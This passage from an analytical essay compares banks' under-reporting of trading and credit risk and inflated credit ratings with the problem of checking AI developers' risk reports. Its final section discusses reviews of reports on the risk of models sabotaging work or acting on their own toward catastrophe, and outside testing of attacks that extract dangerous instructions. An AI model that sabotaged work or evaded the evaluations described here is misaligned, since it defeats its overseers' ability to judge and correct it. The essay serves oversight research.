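| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4, rising to 3.85 | 11% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 22% |

In the yellow zone, the supervisor should normally raise the multiplier unless the bank can show that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is almost automatic, and the supervisor can also stop the bank from using its model.

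The Committee chose three zones because no single cut-off separates good models from bad ones. If returns are normally distributed, a model with 97% coverage instead of 99% gives an estimate of $18.8 million instead of $23.3 million, about a fifth too low. If supervisors rejected models with seven or more breaches, they would still accept this one 37.5% of the time. If they rejected models with five or more, they would reject nearly 11% of accurate ones.

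### What a shading bank saves

Two other hypothetical banks have the same trading risk as the accurate one but report estimates that cover only 97% and 95% of days, respectively. The table uses the Committee's breach probabilities and assumes that supervisors apply the multipliers mechanically and the banks don't change their reports.

| | Accurate bank | 97% bank | 95% bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported one-day value at risk | $23.3 million | $18.8 million | $16.5 million |
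| Capital needed at a multiplier of 3 | $221 million | $178 million | $157 million |
| Average multiplier after a year of breaches | 3.05 | 3.63 | 3.94 |
| Average capital needed after that year | $225 million | $216 million | $206 million |

The 97% bank saves $43 million until its breaches raise its multiplier. Even then, it needs slightly less capital on average than the accurate bank. The Committee meant the higher multipliers to bring a faulty model back to the 99% standard. For example, five breaches in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and under a normal distribution a multiplier of about 3.4 makes up for that. This corrects the shortfall but adds no penalty, so like a fine equal to the gain, it deters a false report only when detection is certain.

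Capping the multiplier at 4 also weakens the deterrent, because a bank that cut its risk estimate by more than a quarter would need less capital than an accurate bank with a multiplier of 3, however many breaches it had. The real deterrents were therefore closer scrutiny and the risk of losing permission to use the model, neither of which appears in the table.

### Too few breaches in calm years, too many in the crisis

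The first studies found that banks overstated their trading risk, the opposite of what one would expect from these numbers. Berkowitz and O'Brien (2001), in *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?*, examined daily results from six large US banks. At four of them, the estimates averaged 1.6 to more than 3 times the loss they were supposed to measure. Pérignon, Deng and Wang (2008), in *Do banks overstate their Value-at-Risk?*, found that the six largest Canadian banks overstated their risk by between 19% and 79%.

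Later samples that include the financial crisis look different. One comes from *Evaluating Value at Risk Models at Canadian Commercial Banks*, a student project (Chen and Zheng, 2010). *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) used another, which covered banks in the United States, Canada and Europe.

| Study | Sample | Breaches expected | Breaches found |
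|---|---|---|---|
| Berkowitz and O'Brien | 6 US banks, mostly 1998 to early 2000 | 36 | 16 |
| Pérignon and colleagues | 6 Canadian banks, before the crisis | 74 | 2 |
| Chen and Zheng | 5 Canadian banks, around the crisis | 43 | 47 |
| Begley and colleagues | 16 banks, 2002–2006 | 0.63 per bank each quarter | 0.09 |
| | The same banks, 2007–2009 | 0.63 | 1.52 |
| | The same banks, 2010–2013 | 0.63 | 0.15 |

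The studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because banks were too cautious in calm years and not cautious enough in the crisis. Even in the early US sample, 14 of the 16 breaches came between August and October 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and a large American hedge fund nearly collapsed.

Backtesting penalties may be one reason for the caution, since supervisors penalize a bank for too many breaches but never for too few. *Comments on "How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?"* (Manganelli, 2001) lists this asymmetry as a cause. But the multiplier alone can't explain caution on this scale. In the worked example, bad luck raises an accurate bank's average capital requirement by only about $4 million. If the bank avoided that increase by overstating its risk by 19%, the lowest figure for the Canadian banks, it would need an extra $42 million of capital.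 A bank would do this on purpose only if it strongly wanted to avoid the scrutiny in the yellow zone or had capital to spare.

Modeling error explains more of the banks' caution. Banks left fee income out of their estimates but included it in their daily results, which made breaches rarer. When Berkowitz and O'Brien subtracted each bank's average daily profit from its results, the average breach rate rose to about 1%, as it should be, although the three most cautious banks barely changed. Several of the most cautious banks also estimated risk separately for each part of the business and added up the estimates. If two desks have unrelated results and each has a value at risk of $10 million, their combined value at risk is about $14 million, but simple addition gives $20 million. The rules required banks that combined separate estimates to use simple addition. Another student project, Lin and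 Qin's *Do banks underestimate VaR diversification?*, found that Canadian banks allowed too little for diversification between 1999 and 2006, but found no support for the same claim about US banks.

Error can also explain the breaches during the 1998 crisis. Supervisors required estimates to reflect at least a year of market history, so an estimate would stay low as a crisis began and high after it ended. Berkowitz and O'Brien compared the banks' models with a simple statistical forecast based only on each bank's past profits and losses. In the three bad months of 1998, the simple forecast rose by 80% to 250% at four of the five banks that had breaches, while the banks' own estimates ranged from 20% lower to 30% higher than before. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) found the same pattern a decade later, with highly conservative estimates before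 the financial crisis and clusters of breaches during it.

Slow models could therefore produce both parts of the record without any bank trying to mislead its supervisor. Supervisors can count breaches to check whether estimates were accurate, but they can't tell from the count what caused any errors.

### Banks that were short of capital

Begley and colleagues tested for strategic reporting by checking whether a bank had more breaches when it had more to gain from a low estimate. A bank that takes larger risks should report a larger value at risk, so its breach rate should stay at one day in 100 however much capital it has. Instead, when a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches the next quarter, compared with an average of 0.54. The comparison controls for each bank's usual breach rate and for market shocks that hit every bank in the same quarter.

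Begley and colleagues estimate that a fall in capital of this size was associated with understating value at risk by about 20%. The banks in their sample needed an average of $1.67 billion of capital for trading risk in 2008, so a 20% understatement would reduce a typical bank's required capital by roughly $330 million.

Another test used the boundary between the green and yellow zones. The fifth breach in a year adds 0.4 to the multiplier, but the sixth adds only 0.1, so a bank that already expects to be in the yellow zone has less to lose from another breach. Banks with four to eight breaches in the previous three quarters averaged 2.38 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.28 for banks with fewer than four.

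The second test is weaker than it looks because only 24 of the observations were on the yellow side, against 392 on the green side, and a bank with several recent breaches may have a bad model. The gap remained (2.48 against 0.50) in a fairer comparison of only banks with two to seven recent breaches. The link between low capital and breaches was also stronger on the yellow side, which a bad model doesn't obviously explain.

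The larger difficulty is that the evidence comes from the crisis. When Begley and colleagues left out mid-2007 to 2009 and kept their full controls, they found no clear link between capital and breaches. The banks that lost the most capital in the crisis may also have been the least prepared for it, which could explain the link. The link still holds when only 2007 is left out, the year unprepared banks would have been most surprised, so strategic reporting seems likely to explain part of it, but the study doesn't prove this.

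Merrouche, Mariathasan and Sizova found in *Risk Modelling* that using more historical data than supervisors required could let distressed banks report lower or less accurate risk estimates. This suggests how a bank might understate its risk without breaking a rule. At the start of a crisis, the extra data come from calm years and can lower the estimate, even though using a longer history looks careful.

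A trading desk may also want a low estimate so that it looks careful or can take larger positions within its limits, and Begley and colleagues note that a bank may want to reassure its lenders. Bank-wide breach counts can't separate these motives from the wish to save capital, since a bank in trouble probably has all of them at once.

### The same borrower with two default estimates

The best evidence of strategic reporting comes from bank lending. Under the Basel II rules, introduced in 2007, large banks could use their own estimates of how likely a borrower was to default within a year. A lower estimate reduced the capital a bank had to hold against the loan. In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied Germany, where 45 banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, a company could therefore have two loans, with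 the default estimate affecting the lender's required capital for only one of them.

Both lenders were estimating the chance that this company would default. For the same company in the same year, estimates were 22% to 29% lower when the bank's required capital depended on them. This reduced the capital required for a typical loan by 12.5% to 17.5%. Interest rates on these loans were, if anything, higher, which suggests that the banks knew about the risk and charged for it.

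Poor modeling can't easily explain this, because these banks didn't show the same bias on loans where the estimate had no effect on capital. Banks with less capital also understated their risk more. Behn and colleagues calculated that using actual default rates would have raised the capital required for the unsecured part of these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The underestimation was much worse for loans that banks made after the reform. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its default estimate didn't change significantly, so banks don't seem to have simply lowered figures they already had. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks may have become less willing to record unfavorable "soft" information, such as doubts about a company's management. Leaving out this information can make an estimate too low without anyone entering a false number, so the misstatement is hard to prove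 and its cost, k, stays small.

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates of banks that held shares of the same large loans. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. Their estimates also explained the interest rates on their loans less well, as one would expect if they priced loans using information they left out of their reports. The data cover 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. Plosser and Santos put the largest effect on a typical loan's risk-weighted value, which determines the capital it needs, at 33% in a 2014 draft and at 20% in a presentation.

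A bank that is bold by temperament might both hold less capital and see less risk. Plosser and Santos address this by comparing each bank with itself at different times, and they still find lower risk estimates when a bank has less capital. The same pattern among banks still in a trial period is harder to explain, because their estimates didn't yet affect how much capital they had to hold. Those banks may have been preparing for approval.

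The two lending studies also differ on which borrowers' risk banks understate most. Behn and colleagues found the most understatement for the safest borrowers, while Plosser and Santos found more for riskier ones. Both explain their result by the same curve, on which required capital rises steeply at low default risks and then flattens. Because the same curve is used to explain opposite results, it gives little support to either, though the studies measured the bias differently.

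Supervisors also shouldn't treat every low estimate as strategic. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, found that nine large US banks gave substantially different estimates of the default risk of the same loans, but only a few banks were consistently high or low.

In Germany, banks' estimates of default risk were too low every year through 2012, in good times and bad, whereas estimates of trading risk were usually too high outside a crisis. This may be partly because supervisors can check trading estimates faster. The median German default estimate was 0.38%, so a supervisor following 250 such borrowers would expect about one default a year. A supervisor following one bank's trading gets 250 results in the same time. Bad trading results also carry a set penalty, whereas Plosser and Santos point out that credit models had no specified penalty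 for poor performance.

### A floor under the banks' own figures

The Basel Committee's later reforms, completed in December 2017, limit how much a bank can gain from using its own models. A bank that uses them must also calculate its risk-weighted assets (its loans and other assets, adjusted for risk) by a standard method. Under a rule called the output floor, its final figure can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard one.

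Suppose the standard method puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 billion and the bank's own models put them at $60 billion. At a basic capital requirement of 8%, the bank would need $4.8 billion of capital under its own models. The floor raises the figure to $72.5 billion and the required capital to $5.8 billion. A bank whose honest estimate is $90 billion can still gain by understating it, but only down to $72.5 billion. If the honest estimate is $65 billion, the bank gains nothing by understating it, but must still hold capital against $72.5 billion, which is $7.5 billion more than its estimate.

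This supports Behn and colleagues' argument that simpler rules, with less room for discretion, may work better than sophisticated ones that supervisors can't enforce. The drawback is that simpler rules can encourage riskier lending. Under the first Basel rules, whole groups of loans had the same capital charge, so banks had a reason to pick the riskier loans in each group. A bank held at the floor has some of that incentive again.

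The floor is being phased in slowly in the EU, whose capital law set it at 50% for 2025 and 55% for 2026, rising in steps to 72.5% in 2030. At 55%, a bank's models can still cut its figure by almost half. Canada moved faster, but its supervisor halted further increases at 67.5% in February 2025. It is therefore too early to judge from these two cases whether a full floor makes banks' estimates more accurate. For trading, the Basel Committee's current *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also covers backtesting of individual trading desks, which makes it harder for one desk's cautious estimates to mask another's careless ones.

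### Testing AI reports without a daily record

An overseer has almost no data for backtesting estimates of catastrophic AI risk. Suppose a developer reports a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, and the true chance is 1 in 100. Ten years would still pass without a catastrophe 90% of the time. If the overseer initially thought the two figures equally likely, ten such years would lower its belief in the higher one only from 50% to 48%. It would take about 300 years of one developer's operations, or 30 years of ten similar developers', to have a 95% chance of seeing a catastrophe, and raising the multiplier after that would be of little use.

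Backtesting could work for more frequent events. A developer might claim that at most 1 in 100 attempts to get dangerous instructions out of its model will succeed. If outside testers made 250 attempts, the Basel zones would apply directly, with the yellow zone starting at five successes and the red zone at ten. But the zones are calculated for independent trials, and an attack that works once will probably work again. Testers would need 250 substantially different attacks, and would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

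Good results on such a test would still be weak evidence about the worst cases. At one of the early US banks, on days when losses exceeded the estimate, they did so by an average of more than four standard deviations. A developer could likewise predict minor failures accurately but be badly wrong about a rare, severe one.

The Basel multiplier is a poor model for AI regulation, because three times a reported risk of zero is still zero. A floor works better when reported risks are very low. For example, a regulator could require minimum security for every model trained with more than a given amount of computing power, whatever risk the developer reported. This would treat some harmless models too strictly, since computing power is a crude measure of danger, but developers would have less to gain from calling a dangerous model safe.

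The lending studies offer a way to check risk estimates without waiting for harm. An overseer could ask several evaluators to assess the same AI model and compare their figures with the developer's. It could also compare the official risk report with estimates the developer made for other purposes, such as buying insurance or deciding how much to spend on security. Those other estimates might reveal what the developer believed, as interest rates did for the German banks.

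Begley and colleagues also propose comparing each bank's breaches with the average for all banks, to distinguish events that surprised every bank from one bank deliberately understating its risk. Similarly, if every AI developer underestimated how well its new models could find software flaws, they most likely made the same honest mistake, but if only one did so while running out of money, an overseer should look much harder at its other reports.

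## Inflated credit ratings and how investors and raters responded

An inflated credit rating makes a company look less likely to default than it is. Investment-grade ratings run from AAA, for the safest debt, down to BBB−, and speculative or "junk" ratings start at BB+. Unlike the banks in the last section, which estimated their own risk, agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch estimate other organizations' risk for a fee. Researchers can study how investors corrected for biased ratings by comparing the ratings with later defaults and with the interest rates investors demanded.

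### Who pays for a rating, and who has to use it

Investors used to pay for credit ratings. Moody's began charging issuers, the organizations that sell the debt, in 1970, and S&P did the same in 1974. Issuers want high ratings because they lower the interest issuers pay. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) explains that an issuer typically pays the agency only if the agency publishes the rating. An issuer that dislikes a proposed rating can refuse it and try another agency, which is called rating shopping. This gives agencies a reason to offer higher ratings.

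Many investors also can't act on their doubts about a rating, because regulations and contracts refer to the published one. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, note that many pension and money market funds may hold only investment-grade debt, and that insurers' capital requirements depend on the ratings of what they own. The manager of a fund limited to investment-grade debt can buy a BBB− bond they think is really junk, but can't buy a junk-rated bond they think is safe. Josephson and Shapiro (2015), in *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance*, found that in their model, ratings inflation gets worse when investors constrained by ratings face stricter minimums.

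Small changes to such rules can change the value of an additional rating. Until July 2005, the Lehman bond index classified a corporate bond by the lower of its Moody's and S&P ratings, so a bond with one BBB− and one BB+ counted as junk. Lehman then added Fitch and used the middle of the three ratings. Under the new rule, a BBB− from Fitch would lift the same bond to investment grade.

### When inflating a rating pays

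In the model by Bolton and colleagues, an agency privately assesses whether an investment is good or bad. Some investors take ratings at face value, while sophisticated ones understand the agency's conflict of interest. If the agency calls an investment good against its own assessment and the investment defaults, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on. As in the reputation condition from earlier, the agency therefore inflates the rating when its fee exceeds the chance of a default multiplied by the future profit it would then lose.

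The fee depends on how many investors are trusting. Suppose there are 100 investors. Without a rating, the issuer can sell one unit to each at a profit of $120,000 a unit, or $12 million in all. With a good rating, each trusting investor will buy two units, but the profit falls to $90,000 a unit because investors need a lower price to buy a second one. The sophisticated investors see through the rating and don't buy. If 90 investors are trusting, the issuer makes $16.2 million, so it would pay up to the difference of $4.2 million for the rating.

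Suppose the agency has $20 million of future profit at stake and its assessments are right 90% of the time. If a bad investment defaults 20% of the time, one that the agency privately considers bad will default 18% of the time, so a lie costs the agency $3.6 million on average.

| Trusting investors | Chance that a bad investment defaults | Fee for a false good rating | Average loss from lying | What the agency does |
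|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | $2.4 million | $3.6 million | Tells the truth |
| 90% | 20% | $4.2 million | $3.6 million | Inflates |
| 80% | 10% | $2.4 million | $1.8 million | Inflates |

The last row keeps the issuer's profits the same and changes only the risk of default. Bolton and colleagues expect more ratings inflation in boom years because more investors are trusting then and fewer defaults expose bad ratings.

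Skeptical readers improve reporting in this model, unlike in the earlier model with a mixed audience. The rating agency earns money from what trusting investors buy, so when too few investors are trusting, lying is no longer profitable.

Competition between rating agencies can make outcomes worse, even when the agencies are honest. In Bolton and colleagues' model, one honest agency produces a better outcome than two, because an issuer with two ratings can publish only the better one and trusting investors don't ask about the other. Bolton and colleagues recommend that issuers pay before they learn the result and that agencies publish every rating an issuer requests. In a 2008 deal with New York's attorney general, the agencies agreed to payment in advance for some products. But an agency that gets its fee whatever it concludes has less reason to do careful work, so Bolton and colleagues also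 want regulators to oversee agencies' methods.

### Inflation from honest raters

Skreta and Veldkamp proposed in 2009 that ratings shopping could inflate ratings even if every agency gave its honest opinion. Issuers had been paying for ratings long before inflation became a serious problem, and Skreta and Veldkamp attributed the change to assets becoming more complex. Agencies tend to agree about a simple asset, so an issuer gains little by asking a second one. They disagree more about a complex asset, so the issuer can choose the rating that errs most in its favor.

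Suppose an asset's true risk is 50 on the 100-point scale. If the asset is simple, honest assessments are spread evenly between 48 and 52, and the lower of two assessments is 49.3 on average. If the asset is complex, honest assessments are spread evenly between 30 and 70, and the lower of two is 43.3 on average. With three agencies to choose from, the lowest assessment of the complex asset is 40 on average.

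Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many assessments there were, just as they can't when a developer publishes only its lowest test reading. A fixed margin would also be much too large for simple assets.

### What changed when issuers paid

In 1974 S&P began charging bond issuers for ratings, as Moody's already did, which allowed a fairly clean test of how issuer payment affects ratings. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P's change, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared.

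Ratings rose by about 20% of a category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this lowered interest rates by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the typical issuer $51,000 a year in 1974.

The comparison uses Moody's ratings as the benchmark, so it can't show whose ratings were more accurate. S&P might have been too strict before 1974. But S&P raised its ratings only on bonds likely to bring it higher fees and on bonds of lower credit quality, whose issuers had more need of a better rating. A general correction for being too strict wouldn't obviously be limited to those bonds.

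In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, Griffin and Tang (2012) studied 916 collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) issued between 1997 and 2007. They had a rare record of what a rating agency's own model implied before the agency chose a rating. A CDO pools many debts and sells claims on them in layers called tranches. The safest tranche gets paid first and usually has a AAA rating, so an issuer wants it to be as large as possible.

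In a 2009 draft on collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), Griffin and Tang report that the rating agency they studied made the AAA tranche larger than its model implied in 84% of cases. The average adjustment was 12.1% of the whole CDO. CDO managers' experience and protections such as insurance did not explain the adjustments, and CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely.

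The adjustments also varied too much for a uniform discount to correct them. Among the fifth of CDOs that looked worst under the model, the agency allowed a AAA share of 69.4%, compared with 42.6% under the model. Among the fifth that looked best, the agency allowed 85.3%, with almost no adjustment. An investor who subtracted the average adjustment of 12.1 points from every AAA share would have put the weakest group at 57.3%, still far too high by the model's standard, and the strongest at 73.2%, which is too low.

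The agency's analysts may have sincerely thought the model was too harsh on unusual deals. Later downgrades suggest they were wrong, but not that they knew it. Griffin and Tang acknowledge that direct evidence of misconduct amounted mainly to a few embarrassing emails among more than two million that US securities regulators examined. But they also found that before April 2007, more than nine in ten of the AAA tranches met only the agency's own default standard for AA, a pattern that is harder to attribute to case-by-case judgment.

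Researchers disagree about how much of the inflation came from issuers shopping for favorable ratings. *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports that agencies were more likely to downgrade tranches that only one agency had rated, which is consistent with issuers hiding less favorable opinions. But *Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one of them. It also found that agencies adjusted their ratings upward when a competitor used more lenient assumptions. These findings fit agencies relaxing their standards to keep business better than they fit issuers exploiting the errors of honest agencies.

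### More competition, less informative ratings

Becker and Milbourn used Fitch's growth to study competition between rating agencies in ordinary corporate bonds. Fitch issued less than a tenth of the ratings in the median industry in 1997 but about a third by 2007, and it grew faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share was higher, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those ratings tracked bond yields less closely.

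Ratings also predicted default less well when Fitch's market share was high. In one comparison, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years when Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high.

One explanation is that competition reduced V in the reputation condition, the future profits an agency could protect by being accurate. Becker and Milbourn found evidence against another explanation, that Fitch grew fastest in industries where companies were already hard to rate. Accounting figures predicted default no worse in those industries. Fitch's share also had no clear connection with industry profits or demand for debt.

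Those checks haven't settled whether competition inflates ratings. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for unobserved differences between industries. The case for an effect of competition is therefore weaker than the case that issuer payment inflates ratings.

### Investors who corrected for inflation

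Investors who suspected that rating agencies favored some issuers could demand more interest from those issuers than from others with the same rating. Jie He, Jun Qian and Philip Strahan tested this in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (2012), using mortgage-backed securities. Large issuers brought agencies more repeat business, so agencies had more reason to please them. During the boom of 2004 to 2006, investors added a safety margin for large issuers by demanding higher yields on their securities than on similar ones from small issuers.

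Prices of the large issuers' securities later fell more than other issuers' did. This supports the investors' suspicion that the large issuers' ratings were more inflated, but it doesn't prove that the investors' margin was too small, since investors can price a risk correctly and still lose money when it comes true.

*Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) found that investors made a similar correction for companies that had used the same rating agency for a long time. These companies had better ratings than others with similar observable characteristics, but didn't default less often. Investors paid less for their bonds, and the yields followed the ratings less closely. Investors seem to have added a margin and given the rating less weight.

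In other cases, investors corrected for inflated ratings in the wrong direction. They paid more for CDO tranches with two ratings, according to *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, even though AAA tranches with two ratings defaulted more often than those with one. Two opinions are usually better than one, but not if each agency relaxes its standards to match the other.

Investors can also discount reports that don't deserve it. Rating agencies began downgrading mortgage-related securities in large numbers in July 2007. deHaan (2016) found in *Financial Crisis and Corporate Credit Ratings* that the damage to their reputation also reduced the use of their ratings of ordinary companies, even though those ratings had a different record.

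None of these studies shows that investors' skepticism made agencies more accurate. A higher yield costs the issuer money, but the agency may lose nothing, particularly if the issuer mainly wants funds limited to AAA securities to be able to buy its securities. A change in the law provides the clearest evidence of how agencies respond to pressure.

### Lower ratings after the Dodd-Frank Act

Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, partly in response to the failed ratings. Agencies had usually defeated lawsuits by arguing that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. Under the act, a plaintiff could proceed by showing that an agency had knowingly or recklessly failed to reasonably investigate a security. The act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to penalize agencies, and let the SEC suspend an agency's registration for a type of security if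 the agency's ratings were inaccurate.

In practice, these penalties fall mainly on ratings that are too high. An investor who loses money on a highly rated bond may sue, but hardly anyone sues when a poorly rated bond turns out to be safe. An agency can therefore protect itself by giving low ratings regardless of what its analysts believe, much as Morris's adviser avoided a recommendation that would look biased.

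Dimitrov, Tang and Palia (2014), in *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, compared corporate bond ratings before the act with those from July 2010 to May 2012. They counted a speculative rating as a "false warning" if the bond did not default within a year.

| | Change after the act |
|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative rating | 1.19 times as high |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high |
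| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | From 1.02% to 0.65% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | From 2.46% to 1.25% |

If 20% of bonds had speculative ratings before the act, the increase in the first row would bring that share to about 23%. Taken alone, this increase could be good news, because ratings had been too high and honest ones would be lower.

The market's weaker reaction to downgrades suggests that agencies overcorrected. Suppose an agency used to downgrade ten bonds a year because of bad news, and four of the ten issuers turned out to be in serious trouble. If the agency had been suppressing equally bad news about ten other bonds and now downgrades those too, eight of the 20 issuers will be in trouble, so investors should react to a downgrade as strongly as before. If it instead downgrades ten sound bonds to protect itself, only four of the 20 will be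 in trouble. A downgrade is then half as likely to mean serious trouble, and investors who understand this will react less strongly.

The bond market's reaction to upgrades didn't weaken, which also fits this explanation, because an agency that wants to avoid blame has no reason to issue an upgrade it doesn't believe in.

The false warnings are weaker evidence. Most speculative bonds don't default within a year even when their ratings are right, and an economic recovery would make defaults even rarer. Dimitrov and colleagues controlled for economic conditions and found no sign that issuers had become riskier. They also found stronger effects in the quarter of industries where Fitch had the smallest share and Moody's and S&P presumably had the most reputation to protect. The odds of a false warning in those industries were 8.2 times as high after the act. However, that comparison relies on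 Becker and Milbourn's interpretation of Fitch's share, which Bae and colleagues' results weaken.

Another part of Dodd-Frank offers a rival explanation. It repealed an exemption that had let companies share private information with rating agencies without publishing it. If agencies knew less, their downgrades would contain less news. *Are Bond Ratings Informative?* found that share prices stopped reacting significantly to rating changes after the repeal, while bond prices still reacted. The agencies argued that the repeal was unlikely to change much, according to *How Dodd-Frank's Revision to Reg FD Affects the Timing of Credit Rating Issuance* (2017). Lost information could explain the weaker reactions, but it is less clear why it would also make ratings lower on average.

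Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam report in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings* that rating changes became more informative after the Dodd-Frank Act, except for highly complex assets. A 2018 paper published by Brookings found that ratings of US state bonds were higher after the act and no less accurate. Overcorrection is therefore a plausible explanation for corporate bond ratings in the two years after the act, but not an established effect of the act on ratings in general.

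One provision of the act made rating agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for new securities. The agencies responded by refusing to let issuers include their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities froze, and the SEC suspended the provision for those securities.

### A paid rater and a developer that reports on itself

Changing who pays a rating agency can alter its incentives because the agency is a paid third party, but this wouldn't work for an AI developer, which reports on its own product. Even for agencies, having investors pay doesn't guarantee accuracy. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports preliminary evidence that investor-paid agencies lean towards ratings that suit their clients' positions, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors.

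An outside evaluator hired by a developer is the closer equivalent of a rating agency, so the lessons about ratings shopping apply best to these evaluators. A developer could ask three evaluators to assess a model and publish only the most reassuring report. Paying evaluators in advance and publishing every completed evaluation, with dangerous details redacted, would deal with this. An overseer could also adapt Griffin and Tang's method by asking for both the final judgment and the result that the evaluator's or developer's written procedure gave, then looking hardest at the cases where the two differ most.

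Overcorrection is probably a greater danger with evaluators than with developers. When an agency rates a sound company too harshly, the company suffers most of the harm. Arthur and Rabarison (2021), in *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk and Corporate Finance*, found that after the act, companies with low ratings borrowed and invested significantly less than similar companies with no rating. Those companies couldn't easily punish Moody's or S&P by leaving, since the two agencies rated nearly every corporate bond that Fitch did. A developer that exaggerates the risk of its own model suffers much of the harm itself, through lost sales or closer supervision. An evaluator that faces lawsuits only for false reassurance might behave as the agencies did, calling every model dangerous or refusing to publish an opinion.

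An overseer could reduce that danger by penalizing careless alarms as well as careless reassurance, just as the Gujarat bonus rewarded accuracy in both directions. But an evaluator's warning about a rare catastrophe is even harder to disprove than a junk rating, because if no catastrophe occurs, precautions may have prevented it.

Bond investors also had advantages that AI overseers lack. They could compare thousands of ratings on a common scale with market prices and a long record of defaults, and they lost their own money if they misjudged how much to discount the ratings. Even so, some of them paid more for CDOs that had a second rating.

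## How AI developers' risk reports have been discounted so far

The AI record is short, and most of it concerns one developer, Anthropic, and one evaluator, METR. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports on its Claude models since October 2025. It has to decide how far to believe Anthropic when the company says its models are safe, while other readers suspect the company of exaggerating the danger.

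### Accepting a conclusion but not its evidence

The first review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic had argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. It gave METR both the redacted and the unredacted drafts, so METR could compare what the public would read with the full text. A similar review for Claude Opus 4.6, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, followed in March 2026. The reviewers thought Anthropic had presented its evidence clearly on the whole, though more analysis would have helped in places.

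METR was much less satisfied two months later. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development, based partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The survey's sample was too small, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's own research had shown that people answer such questions poorly. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no".

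Small samples are a particular problem when the reassuring result is that nobody said yes. If none of 15 people say that a model could do their job, as many as 18% of their colleagues could still say that it could.

METR said that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had had to rely on the report alone. But it agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field. (The second reason is an argument from silence, and is only as good as the chance that someone would have noticed and spoken up.)

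METR gave Anthropic's survey little weight and then looked at other evidence, which could have moved its estimate in either direction. A rule-of-thumb discount, such as a fixed safety margin, raises the risk figure regardless of the evidence. Suppose a developer reports a risk of 10, and the overseer gives the report a weight of 0.2 and other evidence a weight of 0.8. If the other evidence also points to 10, the overseer acts on 10. If it points to 30, the overseer acts on 26. An overseer that added a fixed margin of 10 to the reported risk would act on 20 in both cases.

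The incentives also differ, because a developer can make its survey count for more by improving it. METR recommended a larger sample, finer answer options and different framing, and asked Anthropic to report other kinds of evidence that might give earlier warning.

Anthropic planned to revise its public report, so METR wrote a second review covering the expected changes. METR still advised readers to use its first review, which describes the report as METR originally received it. METR (2026) had likewise published reviews of two versions of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. Keeping the earlier version gives developers a reason to make a strong argument the first time, because they would lose nothing by trying a weak one if they could quietly fix whatever a reviewer caught.

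### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

The most revealing case so far concerns how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has an early-warning threshold for this. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), Anthropic reaches the threshold when overall progress in capabilities is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase is plausibly due to AI automating research rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

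In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code Anthropic put into production.

METR had also read a private version of the report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, but thought it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time".

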